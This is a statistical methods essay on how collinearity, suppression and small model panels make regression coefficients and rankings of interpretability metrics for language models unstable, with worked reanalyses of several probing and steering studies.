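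With two predictors, the VIF depends only on how strongly they correlate with each other. The sign flip also depends on the ratio of the weaker outcome correlation to the stronger, which can be arbitrarily small. Suppose two metrics correlate with steerability at 0.50 and 0.04, and with each other at only 0.10, which gives a VIF of 1.01. The weaker metric still gets a negative coefficient, −0.01.

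The VIF ranges only from 1.07 to 1.13 across the study's ten tabulated conditions. In the eight conditions where both predictors correlate negatively with the score, the ratio runs from 0.17 to 0.67, and only the decoder's subword test, at 0.17, falls below the correlation between the predictors. The subword test on the 125-million-parameter model comes close, with a ratio of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.25. Predictability correlates with the score at −0.057 there, but the formula gives it a coefficient of −0.004, which is why Houghton and colleagues report no effect of predictability in that model.

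Kalnins and Praitis Hill argue in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* that VIF thresholds have no logical basis, and that dropping a variable lowers the VIF whether or not the variable belongs in the regression. They advise researchers to check that the coefficients of correlated predictors have the expected signs. This check would have caught the decoder's flip, but a researcher who expected every coefficient to have the same sign as its predictor's correlation with the outcome would also reject sound regressions, such as the earlier one with metrics A and B. The expected sign has to be the sign with the other predictors held fixed, and few theories are specific enough to predict it.

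### Two flips that did not happen

The appendix marks Whisper's decoder subword test and both of its encoder tests as sign flips, but the two encoder rows are errors. The table below shows all four Whisper conditions recomputed from the published correlations.

| Condition | Correlation of frequency | Correlation of predictability | Coefficient of frequency | Coefficient of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
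| Decoder, preposition probe | −0.079 | −0.193 | −0.022 | −0.186 |
| Decoder, subword probe | −0.022 | −0.129 | 0.019 | −0.135 |
| Encoder, preposition probe | 0.013 | −0.017 | 0.020 | −0.023 |
| Encoder, subword probe | 0.039 | −0.018 | 0.049 | −0.033 |

In the encoder, the two predictors correlate with the score in opposite directions. Houghton and colleagues apply the inequality without the change this requires. The predictors' correlation of 0.306 exceeds both ratios (−0.75 and −0.47), but no coefficient changes sign.

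The subword encoder shows cooperative suppression, although Houghton and colleagues conclude that there is no suppression in the encoder because its coefficients keep their signs. When both predictors are in the regression, the coefficient for frequency goes from 0.09 to 0.19 and the one for predictability from −0.04 to −0.14, again by more than the formula gives. Houghton and colleagues write that predictability has a negative effect throughout, but in the subword encoder its interval excludes zero only in the joint regression. They therefore rely on the joint coefficient for predictability in the encoder, but set aside the joint coefficient for frequency in the decoder.

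They also leave the subword tests on the two larger BabyLM models out of the table, because predictability barely correlates with the score in those tests, and they call this a separate phenomenon. But a sign flips most easily when the correlation is near zero. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, predictability has a credible positive coefficient of 0.14, which the main text presents as a positive effect. If frequency correlates with the score at about −0.2 there, as it does in the smallest model, any correlation for predictability weaker than −0.05 would produce a positive coefficient. This explanation is a guess. In the 350-million-parameter model, predictability has a coefficient of −0.87 and a correlation that is also near zero. The two-predictor formula cannot produce that combination if frequency's correlation is negative, so the random intercepts or the interaction must matter a good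 deal in that model.

### Masked effect or redundant predictor?

Houghton and colleagues call the decoder's positive coefficient an artefact. In their interpretation, frequency has a real negative effect on the probe's score, and the joint regression masks it. They also discuss an alternative, in which frequency correlates with the score only because frequent phrases tend to be predictable. If so, the joint regression is correct, and frequency adds nothing once predictability is known.

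They prefer masking because frequency's coefficient alone differs from its joint coefficient, but redundancy also produces such a difference. A fully redundant frequency would correlate with the score at −0.039 and have a joint coefficient of zero. The observed values are −0.022 and 0.019, and the credible interval for the joint coefficient easily includes zero. Adding frequency to predictability raises R-squared by about 0.0003, according to the two-predictor formula.

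The sign may not have flipped. Neither of frequency's two decoder coefficients is credible, and their intervals overlap between −0.11 and 0.01. Houghton and colleagues treat frequency in the encoder, with the preposition probe, as indistinguishable from zero for this reason. The same reasoning would apply to the decoder's subword test, although its coefficient comes closer to being credible.

The best argument on their side comes from the other tests. Frequency keeps a credible negative coefficient, with predictability in the regression, in all eight tests on text models and in the decoder with the preposition probe. It would be a little odd if this effect vanished because the probe's training set became broader. The subword probe at the decoder's last layer is also the least accurate in the study, at 84 per cent on "up" inside words it had not seen, so a weak effect could be lost in measurement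 noise, which is different from being masked by suppression.

The main text describes each coefficient as an effect "above and beyond the other" predictor, which is what the study set out to estimate. By that standard, the frequency effect did not replicate in the decoder's subword test. Houghton and colleagues say it did, but they base this on the coefficient of frequency alone, which measures a different effect.

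### What does fixed predictability leave free?

Frequency and predictability both depend on the phrase count $c$. If predictability stays fixed, $c$ can rise only if $w$, the count of the verb's other uses, rises in the same proportion. For example, a verb that occurs 1,000 times with "up" and 9,000 times without it forms a phrase as predictable as that of a verb that occurs 10,000 times with "up" and 90,000 times without it, but the second phrase is ten times as frequent. The joint coefficient for frequency compares pairs like this one, so it measures whether the verb's overall frequency matters.

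Someone could just as well hold $w$ fixed instead. Since predictability is $\log c - \log w$, a regression on $\log c$ and $\log w$ has the same fitted values as the original (leaving the interaction aside), because

$$b_F \log c + b_P(\log c - \log w) = (b_F + b_P)\log c - b_P \log w$$

Here $b_F$ and $b_P$ are the coefficients before standardization. In the Whisper data, frequency and predictability have similar ranges, about 12 and 14 in natural logarithms. If their standard deviations are similar too, the coefficient for frequency with $w$ fixed is roughly 0.05 − 0.78, or −0.7. It would be positive only if the standard deviation of predictability were at least about sixteen times that of frequency.

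The coefficient of frequency is 0.05 with predictability fixed, around −0.7 with the verb's other uses fixed, and −0.09 with neither fixed. The first two come from the same regression written in two ways, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is the artefact. Phrases tend to score lower when they gain occurrences while their verb's other uses stay the same, but these data show no such tendency when a phrase gains occurrences in step with its verb.

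### Three diagrams for the same correlations

Choosing what to hold fixed becomes a causal problem when the question is how frequency affects the model. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, treat all such reversals as one "reversal paradox". Arah (2008) replied, in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, that statistics can show the reversal but can't explain it. The explanation depends on which variables cause which, and that knowledge comes from outside the data.

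Causal diagrams show the assumptions as arrows from each cause to its effect. In the three diagrams below, F is frequency, P is predictability, Y is the probe's score and U is an unmeasured variable. F may also affect Y directly in each one. All three can reproduce the decoder's correlations exactly, assuming linear effects and no other causes.

| Diagram | Role of predictability | Effect on the score of raising F by one standard deviation |
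|---|---|---|
| F ← P → Y | Common cause | 0.019 |
| F → P → Y | Mediator | 0.019 + 0.306 × (−0.135) = −0.022 |
| F → P ← U → Y | Collider | −0.022 |

If predictability affects both a phrase's frequency and whether the model treats it as a unit, the raw correlation mixes the effect of frequency with the effect of predictability. This could happen if some verbs naturally go with "up", which makes their phrases more common and also leads the model to treat them as units. Frequency's coefficient in the joint regression then measures its own effect, and the raw correlation is misleading.

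Predictability may be a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. People who use a phrase a lot may come to expect "up" after the verb, and that predictability may then change how the model represents the phrase. If so, holding predictability fixed removes this route and leaves only frequency's direct effect, 0.019. The total effect is the raw correlation, −0.022. Houghton and colleagues would then be right that frequency has a negative effect overall, even though its direct effect would be positive.

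A collider is a common effect of two other variables. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the example of two independent diseases, either of which puts a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those who have one disease are less likely to have the other, since one is enough to explain the admission. Controlling for a collider creates an association in the same way. For the phrases, U might be how idiomatic the phrase is, if idiomatic phrases are more predictable and also have lower scores for reasons other than their predictability. Among equally predictable phrases, the more frequent ones would then tend to be less idiomatic, which would raise frequency's coefficient. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education research, has a worked example in which the true effect of one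 variable on another is 0.20, but the estimate is −0.19 after controlling for a collider.

The correlations rule out some diagrams. *Factorization of the Partial Covariance in Singly-Connected Path Diagrams* (2020) proves that controlling for a variable cannot reverse a sign when at most one path connects any two variables. If frequency acted only through predictability, with no direct arrow, its joint coefficient would be zero rather than positive. So a flip too large to be noise means that at least two paths connect some pair of variables. But the decoder's interval includes zero, so the single path through predictability remains possible.

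Time order sometimes helps researchers decide whether to adjust for a third variable. *Response to: Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Gilthorpe and Tu, 2020) gives a simple rule. A variable that comes before the supposed cause is a confounder, so researchers should adjust for it, and one that comes after is a mediator, so they should not, unless they want the direct effect. Arah's commentary contains a counterexample. Current weight comes after birth weight, but an unmeasured genetic cause may affect both, which would put current weight on a confounding path between birth weight and blood pressure. Estimating the effect of birth weight would then require adjusting for current weight, even though it comes later.

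The corpus containing the phrases existed before the model's activations, so the activations can't have affected it. But this order doesn't separate the phrases' frequency from their predictability, because the researchers compute both from the same counts in the same corpus.

Fit statistics can't identify the causal order either. Cintron and Thoemmes show in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* that the usual three-variable mediation model is one of a set of models that no data on those variables can distinguish. With an arrow between every pair of variables, the set contains six models, one for each causal order.

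Evidence that could decide has to come from changing the corpus. The BabyLM models are small enough to retrain, and a researcher could edit their training text in three ways:

- Adding sentences with the phrase, and other uses of the verb in proportion, raises frequency and leaves predictability alone.
- Removing other uses of the verb raises predictability and leaves frequency alone.
- Adding only sentences with the phrase raises both.

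If the first edit left the probe's score unchanged, frequency would be redundant in the rival reading's sense. If the score fell, frequency would have its own effect. For Whisper, the same experiment would need a speech model and edited audio. Without that experiment, researchers could still test one version of the collider diagram using ratings of how idiomatic each phrase is, and more recordings would narrow the interval around 0.05.

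### Word frequency and context over training

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) met the same problem on a larger scale in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, and they trusted the joint coefficients. They measured a model's behaviour by the log-probability it gives to a word in context. Their predictors are again properties of text, not of a model's internals. They used over 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with three architectures and 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

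They first correlated the log-probabilities of about 78,000 words with each predictor separately. An n-gram probability is the probability of a word given the n − 1 words before it, estimated from counts in a corpus, so a unigram probability is the word's frequency. Semantic similarity is the cosine between a word's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) and the average embedding of the words before it. They then standardized all variables and regressed the log-probability on unigram probability, 5-gram probability and similarity together.

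Both analyses show the same broad course of training. Models first match word frequencies, then move away from them and towards longer n-grams, and larger models move further. The three predictors account for 86 to 98 per cent of the variance when the unigram coefficient peaks, and for at least half from then on. R-squared is almost the same on held-out words.

The raw correlations and the regression differ on similarity. Michaelov and colleagues computed it with two sets of embeddings, one from Wikipedia and one from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The Common Crawl version has clearly higher raw correlations with the models' log-probabilities, which peak at about the same time as those for unigram probability. It also correlates more strongly with unigram probability itself, at 0.67 to 0.69, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for the Wikipedia version. Most of the difference between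 the two versions disappears once the regression includes unigram and 5-gram probability. The Common Crawl version is still the better choice for a researcher who can compute only one of the two, but the choice hardly matters for someone who already has word frequencies.

The raw correlation and the regression coefficient probably also have opposite signs for 5-grams early in training. While the unigram coefficient is rising, the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero. The models' predictions at that stage closely follow word frequency, and common words tend to have higher 5-gram probabilities, so the raw correlation with 5-gram probability should be positive. If it is, this is a sign flip like the one in Whisper's decoder. A model that has only just learned which words are common is unlikely to have learned much about sequences, so the regression probably isn't masking a real early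 sensitivity to five-word sequences. The redundancy reading is the natural one here, but the support for it comes from what people know about training, not from the correlations. Redundancy alone would give a coefficient of zero, so the small dip needs some further cause, perhaps a relation that isn't quite linear.

Late in training, the unigram coefficient remains positive even when the regression includes 5-gram probability. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models still give common words too much probability relative to their 5-gram probability. They may be right, but 5-gram estimates are unreliable for rare sequences, and they fall back on shorter sequences when the full one never occurs in the corpus. The best available guess of a word's true probability would therefore also give some weight to the word's frequency, so even a model that predicted text perfectly would probably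 have a positive unigram coefficient in this regression.

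## How does collinearity make a ranking of metrics unstable?

Each coefficient is estimated from a limited number of models, datasets or concepts, and a different sample would give a different estimate. When the metrics are strongly correlated, the data may barely determine each coefficient, and the estimates can vary enough between samples to change the ranking of the metrics.

### The standard error of a coefficient

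The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across repeated samples. For the standardized coefficient of metric $j$, in a regression with $k$ metrics and $n$ cases, it is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\beta_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2}{n - k - 1} \times \text{VIF}_j}, \qquad \text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is from the full regression, and $R_j^2$ is the share of metric $j$'s variance that the other metrics predict. The VIF follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which shows that metric $j$'s coefficient is the slope on its residual, the part of metric $j$ that the other metrics don't predict. This residual has a variance of $1 - R_j^2$, and a slope is hard to estimate when the variable hardly varies.

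Take an invented case with 35 models, about as many cases as several of the steering studies had. Two metrics, A and B, correlate with each other at 0.95, and together they give an R-squared of 0.80. The VIF is 1 / (1 − 0.9025) = 10.3, so the standard error of each coefficient is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{32} \times 10.3} = 0.25$$

If the metrics were uncorrelated and R-squared were the same, it would be 0.08. Six models with uncorrelated metrics would give about as precise an estimate of each coefficient as these 35 do.

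Suppose the true coefficients are 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B, so that A seems twice as important. The errors in the two estimates correlate at −0.95, so a sample that overestimates one coefficient usually underestimates the other. This raises the standard error of the difference between them to 0.50, which is larger than the true difference of 0.30. B would receive the larger coefficient in about 27 per cent of samples and a negative coefficient in about 12 per cent. The sum of the two coefficients, 0.90, has a standard error of only 0.08, so we can estimate the metrics' combined effect much more precisely than how much each contributes.

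In the next table, only the correlation between the metrics varies. The number of models stays at 35, the R-squared at 0.80 and the true difference at 0.30.

| Correlation between metrics | VIF | Standard error of each coefficient | Samples that reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.56 | 39% |

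Researchers often treat a VIF above 5 or 10 as a warning. At a correlation of 0.80 the VIF is well below both thresholds, yet one sample in eight or nine gets the order wrong. No threshold could be right for every ranking, because the risk also depends on the sample size and on how far apart the true coefficients are. (A low VIF doesn't rule out a sign flip either, as the Whisper decoder showed.)

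Predictors with moderate VIFs can still share most of their variance. *Persuasion Index* (2026) scores texts on 15 dimensions of persuasion and enters all the scores in one regression. At the median VIF of 3.41, the other 14 dimensions predict 71 per cent of a dimension's variance, although the paper takes this VIF as a sign that most dimensions carry largely independent variance. For style, which has the highest VIF (27.4), the other dimensions predict 96 per cent.

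### Directions in which the metrics barely vary

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, explain both the noise and the odd signs through the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix of the predictors. Each eigenvector is a weighted combination of the predictors, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that combination. With two metrics that correlate at $r_{AB}$, the combinations are their sum, with an eigenvalue of $1 + r_{AB}$, and their difference, with an eigenvalue of $1 - r_{AB}$. Least squares works out how the outcome relates to each combination and divides by the eigenvalue:

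$$\begin{pmatrix} \beta_A \\ \beta_B \end{pmatrix} = \frac{r_{yA} + r_{yB}}{2(1 + r_{AB})} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{r_{yA} - r_{yB}}{2(1 - r_{AB})} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the invented case, A correlates with the outcome at 0.885 and B at 0.870. The first term gives each metric 0.45. The second term is the 0.015 gap between the two correlations divided by 0.10, which adds 0.15 to A and subtracts 0.15 from B. The coefficients are therefore 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B. If noise reversed the gap, they would swap. If the correlations were 0.90 and 0.85 instead, the coefficients would be 0.95 and −0.05.

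Sharma and colleagues call the directions with small eigenvalues soft modes, because the coefficients can change a lot along them with little effect on the fit. Swapping the 0.60 and 0.30 coefficients would lower R-squared by only 0.009. A regression can therefore predict well, including on held-out cases, while its coefficients are unreliable.

The same thing happens with many predictors, where each eigenvector contributes to the coefficients in inverse proportion to its eigenvalue. Suppose the predictors have a natural order and each correlates most strongly with its neighbours, as measurements at successive layers of a model might. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues then tend to alternate in sign from one predictor to the next. Least squares amplifies these eigenvectors most, so neighbouring predictors that measure nearly the same thing can get large coefficients with opposite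 signs.

### Which problems does more data cure?

Sharma and colleagues tested this account on two physics datasets, both far larger than most panels of language models. The first covers 21,263 superconducting materials, and the outcome is the temperature below which each one superconducts. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten summary statistics for each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass. The second covers 40,000 particles from simulations of a glass-forming liquid. The outcome is how far each particle moves, and the 60 features are six measures of its surroundings, each averaged at ten different length scales.

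They first drew 500 samples with ten cases per feature, which many researchers would consider adequate. The standard deviation of a weight across samples was often at least as large as its average. They then repeated this with 200 cases per feature (16,200 materials and 12,000 particles). The averages hardly changed, but the scatter shrank substantially, as the formula predicts (by a factor of about 4.5 for 20 times the data). R-squared was about 0.74 in both datasets and almost the same on test data, so the regressions weren't overfitting.

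The opposite signs remained. For example, the mean and geometric mean of the atomic masses correlate strongly with each other, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights have opposite signs. The weighted mean of the atomic radius has one of the largest weights in the regression, although its VIF is around 10,000.

The scatter between samples and the sign pattern that remains in a large sample are separate problems. The scatter is ordinary noise that collinearity has magnified, and enough data will remove it. In the invented case with a correlation of 0.95, reducing the risk of a reversed ranking to 2.5 per cent would take about 345 models instead of 35. The sign pattern is a property of the population, so more models would only make the estimate of it more precise.

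Sharma and colleagues count these persistent signs as a failure of physical consistency, which seems too strong. The mean exceeds the geometric mean by more when the atoms in a material differ more in mass, so a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other amount to a weight on how unequal the masses are. That inequality could really influence the critical temperature, or its weight could be a side effect of fitting a straight line to a curved relation. The regression also contains several other measures of spread, which makes it hard to interpret what this difference adds. Either way, neither weight shows whether atomic mass matters.

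### What ridge regression repairs

A common remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ an eigenvalue, ridge divides by $\lambda + \alpha$ where least squares divides by $\lambda$. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.1 hardly affects the contribution of the metrics' sum (eigenvalue 1.95) but cuts the contribution of their difference (eigenvalue 0.05) by two thirds.

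On both physics datasets, a penalty of 0.1 made the weights much more stable at ten cases per feature and removed most of the alternation in sign. The penalty also lowers the VIF. Sharma and colleagues prove that a version of the VIF for ridge regression cannot exceed $1/(4\alpha)$ for any predictor. In seven datasets, they found that the largest VIF was close to this bound over a wide range of penalties.

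The more stable weights aren't necessarily easier to interpret. In the invented case, the penalty changes the coefficients of A and B from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.48 and 0.38, so A's goes from twice B's to about a quarter larger, while R-squared falls by only 0.003. Researchers usually choose the penalty that predicts best on data the model has not seen, but the prediction error is nearly flat along the soft modes, so it gives very little information about how to split the credit between similar metrics. The split is instead determined by the penalty, which pushes it towards even. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically with the penalty when the predictions barely change, and they see no fundamental reason to prefer one penalty value for interpretation.

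They also found that the ridge weights tended to have the same signs as the zero-order correlations. This offers little reassurance, because a strong enough penalty will produce matching signs in any dataset. As the penalty $\alpha$ grows, the ridge weights approach the zero-order correlations divided by $\alpha$.

With two metrics, ridge does nothing at all for the ranking. The difference between the coefficients is

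$$\beta_A - \beta_B = \frac{r_{yA} - r_{yB}}{1 - r_{AB} + \alpha}$$

and the penalty changes its size but never its sign. Every sample in which least squares ranks the metrics wrongly is one in which ridge does too, so the error rate stays at 27 per cent. The error bars on the coefficients are smaller, which could easily give a researcher more confidence in the ranking than it deserves.

### Intervals that overlap zero

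In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) encountered collinearity when trying to explain why language models do better in some languages than in others. They tested seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. One of their predictors was an interpretability metric, the similarity between a model's middle-layer activations for sentences in a language and its activations for the same sentences in English. The other predictors described the language or the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. They estimated all the coefficients jointly in a Bayesian regression that also included terms for each language's script and family, and random intercepts for languages, models and language-model pairs.

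Each coefficient below is the change in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. Brackets show 90 per cent credible intervals.

| Predictor | Understanding tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations to English | 0.065 (0.051 to 0.079) | 0.094 (0.074 to 0.116) |
| Resource class (how much data and tooling the language has) | 0.022 (−0.005 to 0.050) | 0.037 (0.002 to 0.070) |
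| Syntactic distance from English | −0.012 (−0.045 to 0.020) | 0.025 (−0.015 to 0.070) |
| Phonological distance from English | 0.009 (−0.004 to 0.020) | 0.007 (−0.012 to 0.030) |
| Geographic distance from English | −0.011 (−0.041 to 0.020) | −0.007 (−0.044 to 0.030) |
| Tokens per word | −0.021 (−0.050 to 0.005) | −0.051 (−0.112 to 0.007) |

Similarity to English clearly ranks first, but the order of the other predictors is uncertain. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that an interval overlapping zero is not evidence that a predictor carries no signal. The three distances correlate with one another and with script and family, so they share variance that the regression cannot assign to any one of them. The effect is clearest for resource class. In a simpler regression that omits similarity to English, its coefficient on understanding tasks is 0.038, with an interval that excludes zero. In the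 full regression, the coefficient falls to 0.022. The simpler regression also omits tokens per word and several random effects, so similarity may not account for the whole drop.

The warning is correct, but it doesn't show that the distances have predictive value. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that the language-level predictors jointly explain 79 per cent of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92 per cent on reasoning tasks. But those predictors include resource class, script and family, which might account for all of the explained variance. A better test would be to remove the three distances together and check how far the percentages fall.

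Some of the difference in the width of the intervals probably comes from sample size rather than collinearity. Similarity to English has a separate value for every pair of model and language, but each distance has only one value per language. The study therefore has at most 63 values from which to estimate the effect of syntactic distance, however many benchmark scores it collects. A separate problem is that the effect of tokens per word differs between models, so the average can be close to zero even when the effect is substantial in some of them.

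As a check, the researchers fitted a gradient-boosted tree model, which does not assume linear effects, and measured importance with SHAP. Similarity to English again ranked first among the linguistic predictors. On reasoning tasks, though, resource class fell below syntactic distance and tokens per word, even though it was the only other predictor whose interval excluded zero in the regression. The tree model only really reproduces the regression's first place, although the researchers say it reproduces the ordering.

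### Resampling a panel of models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, took more precautions than most. They asked 77 open-weight models which of two objects is more similar to a third, and built a map of 128 concepts from each model's answers. Their outcome is how well each map matches one built from human judgements. The predictors are features of a model's design and training, such as its size and whether it was instruction-tuned, rather than measurements of its activations.

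The number of attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) per layer correlates with the match at 0.52, but its coefficient is −0.045 and statistically significant in a regression with all the other predictors and a random intercept for each model family. To check for collinearity, Studdiford and colleagues computed generalized VIFs, which extend the VIF to predictors with several categories. No significant predictor exceeded even their intermediate threshold. They add that collinearity leaves the estimates of such a regression unbiased. That is true, but an unbiased estimate is right only on average over many samples, so the estimate from a researcher's single sample can still be far off.

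They also refitted the regression on 10,000 random subsets of 50 models, and the results agreed with the originals. When they replaced the objects with 213 emotion words, the sign flip appeared again, with a coefficient of −0.178. These checks make it unlikely that a few odd models or the choice of concepts produced the flip.

Random subsets of 50 of the 77 models are weaker evidence of what a new panel of models would show, because two such subsets share about 32 models on average. For a simple mean, the spread across these subsets would be only about 60 per cent of the spread across independent samples of 50, and something similar should hold for a coefficient. The emotion words don't help with this, since the models and the correlations among their design features are the same for each word. The panel also contains several versions of some models. For example, four versions of the 7-billion-parameter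 OLMo 2 differ in their training but all have 32 attention heads, so the panel has fewer than 77 independent observations of the effect of the number of heads.

If the negative coefficient is real, it may reflect the width of the heads more than their number, because at a given embedding width, a model with more heads usually has narrower ones.

### A strong correlation over seven models

A small panel of models can give a misleading correlation even without collinearity. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks that measure the safety of AI agents. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and Wang and colleagues scored how often each model correctly recognised the harmless ones. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks. The two safety scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.64 over the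 first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 over 18 models.

This was a zero-order correlation, so collinearity cannot have affected it. Seven models are too few for a reliable correlation. Two unrelated rankings of seven models will have a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction about a quarter of the time, and a quarter of the random seven-model subsets that Wang and colleagues drew from their 18 models reached that level. Another of their early correlations, between the R-Judge score and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 0.85 over the first nine models to 0.16 over 20.

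The value of 0.02 is also unstable. Leaving out all of one developer's models changed it to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. Larger panels reduce the noise, but the result can still be wrong if the mix of models is unusual. *BenchScope* (2026) found significant negative correlations for 6 of 15 benchmark pairs in a curated set of 188 models, while all 15 pairs correlated positively over the full leaderboard of 4,576. The paper attributes most of the reversal to a different mix of model sizes.

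In a regression on a small panel, the coefficients already have large variances because there are few models, and collinearity multiplies those variances by the VIF. Small panels also produce collinearity by chance. If $k$ metrics are unrelated in the population, the others will still explain an average of $(k - 1)/(n - 1)$ of each metric's variance in a sample of $n$ models. With four metrics, this share is 9 per cent for 35 models and 50 per cent for seven.

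Uppadhyay and colleagues found an extreme case in their text-generation benchmarks, which covered only 12 languages. Nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language, so the regression could not separate the effect of the script from that of the language. When they added the language features, the estimated standard deviation of the unexplained variation between languages rose from 0.014 to 0.304, when it should have fallen. They left the breakdown for these benchmarks out of their main analysis.

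## Does a metric that survives statistical controls carry a signal of its own?

When a new metric still correlates with the outcome after controls for established metrics, researchers often conclude that it measures something the others miss. Raju makes this argument in *The Geometric Canary* for a metric called supervised stability, which has a partial correlation of 0.62 to 0.76 with steering after controls for how well the classes separate. A metric with no signal of its own can also have partial correlations of this size.

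### A stability metric and a steering test

Raju studied embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector (its embedding) and generate nothing. Supervised stability compares two lists that cover every pair of texts in a labelled dataset. One list holds the cosine distances $D_X$ between the embeddings. The other, $D_y$, holds zero for pairs with the same label and a fixed positive number for pairs with different labels. The metric is the Spearman correlation between the lists:

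$$\text{stability} = \rho_s(D_X, D_y)$$

With two equally common labels, this is about 1.73 × (P − 0.5), where P is the chance that a random pair with different labels is further apart than a random pair with the same label. The average on SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, is 0.23, so P is about 63 per cent.

The metric therefore itself measures how well the classes separate. Raju interprets its partial correlation as showing that the reliability of class structure under perturbation matters for steering, but computing the metric involves no perturbation. The documentation for Raju's software, Shesha's *Core API*, calls the same quantity "supervised alignment". Raju also tested an unsupervised version that checks consistency by comparing distances computed from two random halves of the embedding's coordinates. Its correlation with steering is only 0.10 on SST-2, and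 after the controls it is close to zero on every task.

The controls are two standard measures of class separation. The Fisher discriminant divides the distance between the class means by the scatter within the classes, much as d′ does. The silhouette score compares each text's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class.

For each model, Raju split the data into two disjoint sets, computed the metrics on one and tested steering on the other:

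1. Train a logistic regression probe to predict the label from the embedding.
2. Take the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction.
3. Add this direction to the embeddings of unseen texts at nine strengths from −2 to 2.
4. Record the largest fall in the probe's accuracy.

A larger fall in accuracy counts as better steering. Raju repeated this with 15 random splits and averaged the results for each model. The synthetic task used generated sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and the MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlations below are Spearman correlations with the fall in accuracy.

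| Task | Models | Stability | Fisher | Silhouette | Stability, controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 69 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.665 |
| SST-2 | 35 | 0.962 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.764 |
| MNLI | 35 | 0.974 | 0.952 | 0.650 | 0.620 |

### The missing partial correlation

Raju concludes that stability has a "unique signal". To show that stability has an advantage over Fisher, we would also need Fisher's partial correlation with stability held fixed. The appendix tables have a dash in the partial correlation column for both Fisher and the silhouette score.

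The published numbers for the synthetic data are enough to estimate a metric's own signal. The reconstruction below ignores the silhouette score and assumes that Raju computed the partial correlations from ranks in the usual way. It uses the fact that two metrics together leave the same share of variance unexplained regardless of which enters first.

Fisher alone leaves 1 − 0.888² = 21.1 per cent of the variance unexplained. Stability's partial correlation of 0.665 means that adding it removes 0.665² = 44 per cent of this, which leaves 11.8 per cent. Stability alone leaves 20.1 per cent unexplained. Adding Fisher reduces that to the same 11.8 per cent, a 41 per cent reduction, so Fisher's partial correlation is √0.41, or about 0.64.

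The partial correlation formula also gives the correlation between the two metrics:

$$\frac{0.894 - 0.888\,r}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.888^2)(1 - r^2)}} = 0.665 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.80$$

(A second solution, 0.9998, would make the two metrics almost identical.) By this reconstruction, Fisher retains 0.64 after controlling for stability, nearly as much as the 0.665 that stability retains after controlling for Fisher. Any argument from the 0.665 that stability has a unique signal therefore applies to Fisher too.

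This result does not depend on leaving out the silhouette score. Silhouette alone leaves 21.0 per cent of the variance unexplained, so Fisher and silhouette together leave at most that much. With stability added, the three metrics leave at most 11.7 per cent. The two separability metrics must therefore have a joint partial correlation of at least 0.65 given stability.

The two-metric calculation fails on the other tasks. On SST-2, it implies that Fisher and stability together leave 9.0 per cent unexplained, but stability alone leaves only 7.5 per cent, and adding a second metric cannot make the fit worse. The silhouette score must therefore have contributed to the control on both SST-2 and MNLI. The MNLI figures don't show whether Fisher adds anything to stability.

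On SST-2, the table's figures for Procrustes alignment limit how much variance Fisher and silhouette together can leave unexplained. Procrustes alignment, which usually measures how closely two sets of embeddings match after a rotation, has the highest raw correlation of any metric there, 0.976, but a partial correlation of only 0.522 after controlling for Fisher and silhouette. Alone it leaves 4.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the three metrics together leave at most that much. Adding it to Fisher and silhouette removes 27 per cent of the variance those two leave, so they leave at most 4.7 / 0.73 = 6.5 per cent. Fisher and silhouette together would then predict steering on SST-2 slightly better than stability does alone, although stability clearly beats each of them separately.

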